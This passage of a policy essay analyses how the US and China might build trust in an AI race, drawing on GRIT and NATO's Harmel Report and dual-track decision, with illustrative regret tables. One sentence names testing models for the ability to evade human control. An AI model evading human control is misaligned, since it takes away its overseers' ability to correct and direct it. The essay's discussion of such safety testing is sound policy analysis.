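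At the lower imitation rate, one unanswered step lowers the probability that the rival is a cooperator from 50 per cent to 22 per cent. But a cooperator answers all three steps only about half the time, so a government that gave up at the first silence would abandon nearly half of the cooperators it tested. If it required only two answers out of three, it would keep 90 per cent of cooperators, but 22 per cent of racers would also pass. Osgood's advice to keep taking steps even when the rival doesn't answer is therefore sound if being fooled does little harm, and less so as the steps get bigger.

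### Possible steps in AI

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* applies reassurance to the AI race in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would promise not to attack China's AI programme and would be open about its own posture. It could also restrain its use of new AI capabilities so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them. The United States and China could work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats them as a base for further measures.

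He expects gradual progress, which would give GRIT the time it needs for several rounds. But he also wants the United States to keep up its investment, so China could answer all of his reassurances without revealing whether it would slow down.

The table compares five steps a government might try. The entries are rough judgements.

| Step | Loss if the rival exploits it | Visibility | Difficulty of faking |
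|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the rival about AI incidents | Small: it learns of some weaknesses | Low, unless the incident becomes public | Low: report minor incidents and hide serious ones |
| Share safety tests | Small, if the tests do not reveal how to build a model | High for the tests, low for how a developer uses them | Low: run the tests and keep racing |
| Promise not to attack AI programmes | Small, if an attack was impractical anyway | High for the promise, low for the intention | Low until a crisis |
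| Disclose computing power | Moderate: it helps the rival choose targets and judge the gap | High for large data centres, low for what their chips are doing | Moderate: outsiders can compare the figures with electricity use |
| Stop one kind of training run and admit inspectors | Larger: progress in that field slows | High inside the inspected sites, low elsewhere | High at those sites, lower if the rival has hidden ones |

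The safest steps are mostly the easiest to fake. Suppose a racer would reciprocate incident reports 70 per cent of the time and an inspected training limit 30 per cent of the time. One reciprocated training limit then raises a government's belief that the rival is not a racer from 50 per cent to 73 per cent, while the same increase would take more than seven reciprocated incident reports. A government could start with incident reports to get officials used to working together, but it should move on to steps that are harder to fake before drawing conclusions about the rival.

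Most real moves so far are near the top of the table. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is one example. Their November agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations is also there because outsiders can rarely see how much a commander relied on software. The November agreement resembles a commitment the Biden administration had put forward by 2023, that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

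The same administration pledged not to run anti-satellite missile tests that create large amounts of debris. This was closer to what Osgood had in mind, because other countries can track debris and would know if the United States broke the pledge. According to Bunn, scores of countries had joined by June 2023, but Russia and China had not. A comparable AI step would need some physical trace, and the closest equivalent is probably power use at a large data centre.

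### Why sceptics expect it to fail

Nuclear history suggests that AI is a bad place to try this. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) uses three case studies to show that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when cheating is hard to conceal, leaders think far ahead, and nobody believes relative material gains are at stake. An AI race nearly reverses these conditions. Cheating is easy to conceal because a developer can copy software in minutes and run it on chips that also do ordinary commercial work. Leaders who think AGI is near have short horizons, and they try to come first for the sake of relative gains. McDonnell's conditions fit better where both countries fear the same third party, which favours starting with Mazarr's example of biological terrorism.

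Vague terms would cause misunderstandings even between honest governments. If the United States and Russia could disagree about what counts as storage, the United States and China could easily disagree about what counts as a training run. A Chinese laboratory might train a finished model for months more and sincerely believe that the limit didn't cover this. American analysts would conclude that China had cheated, and the test would have misjudged a cooperative rival.

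Trust earned on small matters may not carry over to large ones either. Bidgood cites an objection from Wheeler (2018) that GRIT has no mechanism to keep a rival honest as the stakes rise, and that the temptation to take advantage grows with each round. A racer could reciprocate every small step while waiting for one worth betraying. The updating example doesn't account for this because it assumes that the rate of imitation stays constant. Osgood's rule about keeping the ability to retaliate limits the damage, but in an AI race it works only if the country can detect the betrayal and catch up afterwards.

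Politics at home can also end the exchange early, as it did in 1963. Horowitz doubted that workers in arms factories would support initiatives that threatened their jobs, and AI companies and their investors have at least as much to lose from a slowdown. Quek and Yeung (2026) argue in *Deescalating a Trade War* that how a country's public and its rival respond when it reciprocates can shape the course of a conflict. A cooperative government with an angry public might answer fewer than 80 per cent of steps, which would make it harder to tell from a racer.

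Some people still think the two countries should try. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* suggests ways for each to reassure the other, in the hope that suspicion will gradually fall. It also warns that volatile policies on trade and other issues are certain to affect the options. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the November agreement on military AI, and Beijing could reasonably have given more weight to the controls than to the agreement.

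Time may be the hardest constraint. If each round takes four months, three rounds take a year, while Graylin puts the American lead at only two or three months. The United States could keep up its pace during the test and limit its concessions to one narrow field. But a conditional cooperator would then see the United States offer small reassurances while racing, just as it would expect a committed racer to do.

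## Deterrence and détente together: the 1967 Harmel Report as a hedge

A government that arms itself while offering reassurance sends a mixed signal, but it may have no better choice if it cannot tell what its rival wants. NATO made this combination its official policy in December 1967. Its members disagreed about how much the Soviet Union still threatened them, but both optimists and pessimists could accept the policy.

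### An alliance in doubt

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command. He also expelled the alliance's institutions from France (Rynning 2017, *The divide*). From 1969 the treaty would let any member leave at a year's notice, and some people feared that NATO would then cease to exist. NATO's online history *Harmel Report* calls the fear unjustified, because one member's departure would not have dissolved the alliance.

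The Soviet Union had stepped back from war over Cuba and Berlin, and many Europeans thought the Cold War had become less dangerous. By 1967 most of the allies also strongly opposed the American war in Vietnam, according to Kaplan (2007). The CIA memorandum *The Harmel Study* (1967) reported that many governments thought their citizens, especially the young, no longer understood why they needed a military alliance.

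The allies also disagreed about Soviet intentions. De Gaulle thought the military confrontation was over and saw the Soviet Union as a possible partner. Paul-Henri Spaak, a former NATO secretary general, warned that the communists had given up none of their aims. Britain was fairly optimistic about détente, the relaxation of tensions between East and West, while West Germany was sceptical.

Pierre Harmel, Belgium's foreign minister, proposed in December 1966 that NATO's members study the alliance's future tasks together. They set up four groups, on East-West relations, relations among the allies, defence, and the world outside the NATO area. The lead authors took personal responsibility for their reports, which committed nobody else. This let them write frankly but made agreement harder. The group on East-West relations worked from a questionnaire about Soviet policy. NATO's archive index,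 *Future Tasks of the Alliance*, lists written comments from Denmark and the Netherlands, along with scenarios by the group's American members.

France objected to anything that looked like a common foreign policy, and its representative called a summary of the four reports "absolutely unacceptable". In November the delegates spent 12 hours on a new draft. Foreign ministers approved the final 17-paragraph version on 14 December 1967.

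### Strength first, then talks

NATO's *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), known as the Harmel Report, gave the alliance two main functions. The first was to keep enough military strength and political solidarity to deter aggression, and to defend its members if deterrence failed. The second was to search for a more stable relationship in which East and West could settle their political disputes, above all the division of Germany. NATO's ministers expected the first function to create a climate of stability and confidence in which the alliance could pursue the second.

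The ministers wrote that "military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary." They promised more work on arms control, including balanced cuts in forces.

Rynning calls the approach "defence first". If the talks failed, a hostile Soviet Union would still face a defended Europe. The ministers wrote only that there was reason to hope Moscow and its allies might eventually see the advantages of a settlement, so a sceptic could sign without expecting a settlement.

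The ministers left other quarrels open. Members did not have to follow a common policy, which helped to satisfy France. The ministers also did not fully resolve whether détente meant gradual steps or a grand settlement that would reunite Germany. West Germany preferred the settlement. In Rynning's view, France and West Germany agreed largely because they had run out of good alternatives. France could hardly oppose détente after promoting it, and West Germany could not pursue it safely outside a solid alliance.

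### The policy in regrets

A small table with invented payoffs shows why governments that disagreed about Soviet intentions could still agree on what to do. A hostile Soviet Union would exploit weakness, while an accommodating one would settle if NATO made a serious offer. Détente alone means relying on talks and letting defences weaken.

| | Hostile Soviet Union | Accommodating Soviet Union | Largest regret |
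|---|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence alone** | 50 (regret 0) | 40 (regret 40) | 40 |
| **Détente alone** | 0 (regret 50) | 80 (regret 0) | 50 |
| **Both** | 42 (regret 8) | 70 (regret 10) | 10 |

Pursuing both is never the best option, whether or not the Soviet Union is hostile, but its largest regret is by far the smallest. It also has the highest average payoff for anyone who puts the chance of a hostile Soviet Union between about 19 and 79 per cent. Suppose a British minister puts that chance at 30 per cent and a West German minister puts it at 70. If they had to choose between deterrence alone and détente alone, the British minister would choose détente and the West German would choose deterrence. If they can pursue both, each prefers that option, so they can agree on a policy while still disagreeing about Moscow.

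The actual disagreement was narrower. According to the CIA, no member government questioned the need for a military deterrent, so the question was whether to add a serious policy of détente. In the table, adding it loses 8 points against a hostile Soviet Union and gains 30 against an accommodating one.

The policy also hedged against a loss of public support within the allied countries. Many governments wanted NATO to manage détente because deterrence no longer seemed enough to justify the alliance to the public. If public support for defence would have faded without talks, deterrence alone might have yielded only 40 points against a hostile Soviet Union. Pursuing both would then have been better whether or not the Soviet Union was hostile, so even someone certain of its hostility should have supported the policy.

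### From force cuts to Euromissiles

In June 1968 the allies signalled their interest in mutual force cuts. The policy was soon tested when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia two months later. NATO took the invasion as a reminder that it needed its defences, but did not drop the idea of talks. Negotiations on conventional forces opened in Vienna in 1973 and continued for more than a decade without success. A wider conference produced the Helsinki agreement of 1975, in which the Soviet Union gained recognition of Europe's post-war borders and every signatory promised to respect human rights. Kaplan traces both negotiations to the Harmel Report.

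In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile, accurate missile that could hit Western Europe but not the American mainland. West German leaders worried that an American president might not risk a Soviet strike on the United States to answer an attack on Europe. In 1978 an American government review compared four responses: a reinforced status quo, new missiles alone, arms control alone, and missiles combined with arms control. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) reports that the review recommended none of them but listed far less serious drawbacks for the combination than for the others. The review's method was close to a regret comparison, but in words instead of numbers. Missiles alone risked a general downturn in relations with Moscow, and the status quo would have done far too little to reassure West Germany.

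On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, and would pursue arms control as a "parallel and complementary" approach. Deployment would begin in 1983, and the talks were meant to make it unnecessary, according to NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979). The decision linked the strength and negotiation that the Harmel Report had put side by side, because the Soviet Union could now influence how many missiles NATO deployed.

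The immediate results were bad. Burr writes that the decision contributed to the collapse of détente, and that some in Moscow saw it as the "last drop", after which they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. Huge crowds in Western Europe protested against the missiles. President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles, but the talks stalled and the first American missiles arrived in late 1983.

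Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed unusually intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker). That was 3 or 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

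### How much credit?

Kaplan credits the Harmel Report with giving the alliance the direction that eventually led to the peaceful end of the East-West conflict. Shea, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, calls it one of the alliance's landmark achievements. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* reports that Helmut Kohl, the former West German chancellor, called the 1979 dual-track decision the most important one on the way to German unification. Kohl was not a neutral judge, because he had pushed the missile deployment through despite mass protests.

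Other historians doubt that Western strength produced the treaty. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied being overawed by American military power. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, credits the trust that grew between Reagan and Gorbachev. In the volume that Gassert and colleagues introduce, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton find that Soviet military planners had begun to rethink nuclear war by the mid-1970s, and that the 1979 decision left the reformers among them less room.

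The timing suggests that the missiles don't deserve all the credit. Since 1981, NATO had combined missiles with an offer to abolish them, yet it got no treaty until the Soviet leadership changed. But the missiles did matter to Gorbachev, who wrote that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head". He also wanted to end the arms race for economic reasons, and might have cut the SS-20s even without the Pershings, though there is no way to test this.

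A hedge can be a good choice even if it never changes the rival. NATO's policy kept Western Europe defended when Soviet leaders would not make a deal, and kept NATO open to negotiating with one who would. There is better evidence for this than for the larger claim that the policy ended the Cold War.

Some allies had backed the offer without much wanting the Soviet Union to accept it. For Britain's defence establishment, Gassert and colleagues write, arms control was "the price, not the prize". When Gorbachev took up the idea of abolishing the missiles, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Kohl had misgivings, because the Warsaw Pact would keep its larger conventional forces. But NATO had made the offer in public, which made it harder to back out of than a private one, and Britain's foreign secretary conceded early in 1987 that the alliance could not now reject the result.

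### Two tracks for AI

A similar policy for AI would maintain American capability, protect laboratories from theft and restrict China's access to chips, while negotiating limits on the most dangerous development and ways to verify compliance. Pascal and Hwang (2019) called for a practical mixture of competition and cooperation in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, and a US government commission on AI later titled a chapter of its final report *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. None of the recent AI proposals appears to cite the Harmel Report.

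CNAS comes closest to the Harmel approach. It argues that rivalry and the need for coordination will remain in tension, and that policymakers should manage that tension instead of choosing one side. The table lists five of its recommendations. The last column is an inference about how each could interfere with the other track.

| CNAS recommendation | Track | How it could interfere |
|---|---|---|
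| Keep American technology and resources from helping China's AI | Strength | China may refuse to talk until the controls end |
| Rehearse when and how to stop China from developing AGI | Strength | Beijing may expect an attack |
| Prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first | Strength | Beijing may treat requests for safety data as spying |
| Track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models | Both | The same information could verify a limit or guide sabotage |
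| Open channels with China and put AGI on the agenda | Negotiation | Officials may delay defences to protect the talks |

CNAS published the list, so Beijing can read all of it. A conditional cooperator would find an invitation to talk in the same document as a plan to rehearse stopping its AGI programme.

Other authors concentrate on the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited exchanges about new threats and how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Officials could discuss these in the government dialogue and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, sees the dialogue as a way out of an escalating conflict. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, reports that many experts in both countries share similar worries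 about where AI is heading, but these experts do not decide how fast either country develops AI.

The 1979 decision was more specific than any of this, because NATO told Moscow how many missiles it would deploy and roughly when. An AI equivalent might be an American announcement that a large state-backed computing programme will begin in 18 months unless the two countries first agree on inspected limits. The announcement would let a conditional cooperator know what it could do to prevent the programme, but it would also give a committed racer 18 months' warning.

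### When one track spoils the other

Deterrence and détente can interfere with each other. British diplomats feared in 1978 that arms control would give the allies "an excuse not to go ahead" with the missiles, and American officials worried that some governments would make the deployments conditional on the talks. Between 1979 and 1985, there also seemed to be a real danger that the missiles would wreck the talks.

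According to the article *MAD problem*, American security officials and technical experts went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI safety, but China sent political officials, who refused to discuss it until Washington lifted its chip controls. Washington had tightened those controls three days before the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen where, Bessent said, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on military AI. Chip controls evidently don't prevent every agreement, though this one required little of either side.

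Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, think the talks would do more harm to the United States. They argue that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that it gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. But a limit that bound both countries equally would not close the gap between them. China would gain on the United States only if it cheated or could still improve something the limit didn't cover, so the strength of their objection depends on the terms and on verification.

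The AI payoffs used earlier, with a first-mover reward of 12 and a shared danger of 30, give a rough idea of how well the two tracks have to work together. Suppose a two-track government keeps its laboratories at nearly full speed while it negotiates, and ends up 2 points worse off than if it had raced when no agreement follows. If the rival is a conditional cooperator and agrees to limits, suppose the government's payoff is 62, a little below the 70 from immediate restraint.

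| | Committed racer | Conditional cooperator | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| **Restraint** | 28 | 70 | 12 |
| **Two tracks, and a cooperator agrees** | 38 | 62 | 8 |
| **Two tracks, and a cooperator sees only racing** | 38 | 38 | 32 |

In the third row, the two-track strategy is a better hedge than either racing or restraint, but in the fourth it is worse than racing, whichever kind of rival it faces. If it is uncertain whether a cooperator will agree, the two-track strategy's average regret is below restraint's 12 only if the cooperator agrees more than five times in six.

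A government willing to use probabilities can accept worse odds. If a cooperator would agree half the time, two tracks have the highest average payoff of the three strategies when the chance that the rival is a committed racer is between 67 and 83 per cent. They suit a government that thinks its rival is probably a committed racer but isn't sure. A government that thinks its rival is probably willing to hold back should slow down first, as in conditional restraint. With error-free monitoring, that strategy's largest regret is only 5.

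The Harmel Report called for "adequate" military strength, and two rivals can both have enough to deter an attack, though they cannot both be ahead. An American programme to protect power grids and secure laboratories is therefore easier to combine with talks than one to stay a generation ahead, because China can accept the first without accepting defeat.

### A balance that does not hold still

NATO had time for slow talks. The negotiations in Vienna made no progress for over a decade, and eight years passed between the 1979 decision and the treaty. In that time, neither side gained the ability to disarm the other. A few hundred extra missiles mattered politically, but both superpowers could still destroy each other. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, talks that take eight years could end after the AI race does.

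Keeping up is also harder to distinguish from racing in AI than in nuclear weapons. A country can maintain a nuclear deterrent by replacing old missiles, but it soon falls behind in AI unless it builds better models, which is also what a country committed to racing would do.

Limits on AI would also become outdated faster. Dodge and Hochberg object that AI is a general-purpose technology, which does not suit the arms-control method of counting weapons and capping them. Inspectors could count Pershing missiles, and a ban on them meant much the same in 2007 as in 1987. Suppose two countries cap the computing power used in a training run, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After three years, developers could stay within the cap and train a model that would have required eight times the limit when the countries signed. The countries could deal with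 this by revising the cap regularly, but each revision would reopen the bargaining.

The superpowers' arms talks of the 1970s had a related weakness, because they covered intercontinental missiles but not intermediate-range ones. This is partly why the SS-20 alarmed West Germany so much. A cap on training runs could likewise push rivals to compete through better algorithms or by running finished models with more computing power.

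There is also no obvious AI equivalent of the missiles' arrival in 1983. CNAS expects the choices facing Washington and Beijing to change as one of them nears AGI, when one reaches it first, and when both have it, but warns that AGI's emergence may be neither sudden nor observable. In that case, a threat to speed up "if China gets close" would leave the two governments arguing about whether China was close.

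The difference in speed also affects when to negotiate. In 1978 British diplomats wanted to settle NATO's missile plans before negotiating, because they thought the alliance would bargain from a weak position without missiles of its own. America's bargaining power over chips, by contrast, may be shrinking. If Chinese companies learn to make good enough chips themselves, an offer to relax the export controls will be worth little to Beijing. Washington therefore has a reason to make that offer while China still needs the chips.
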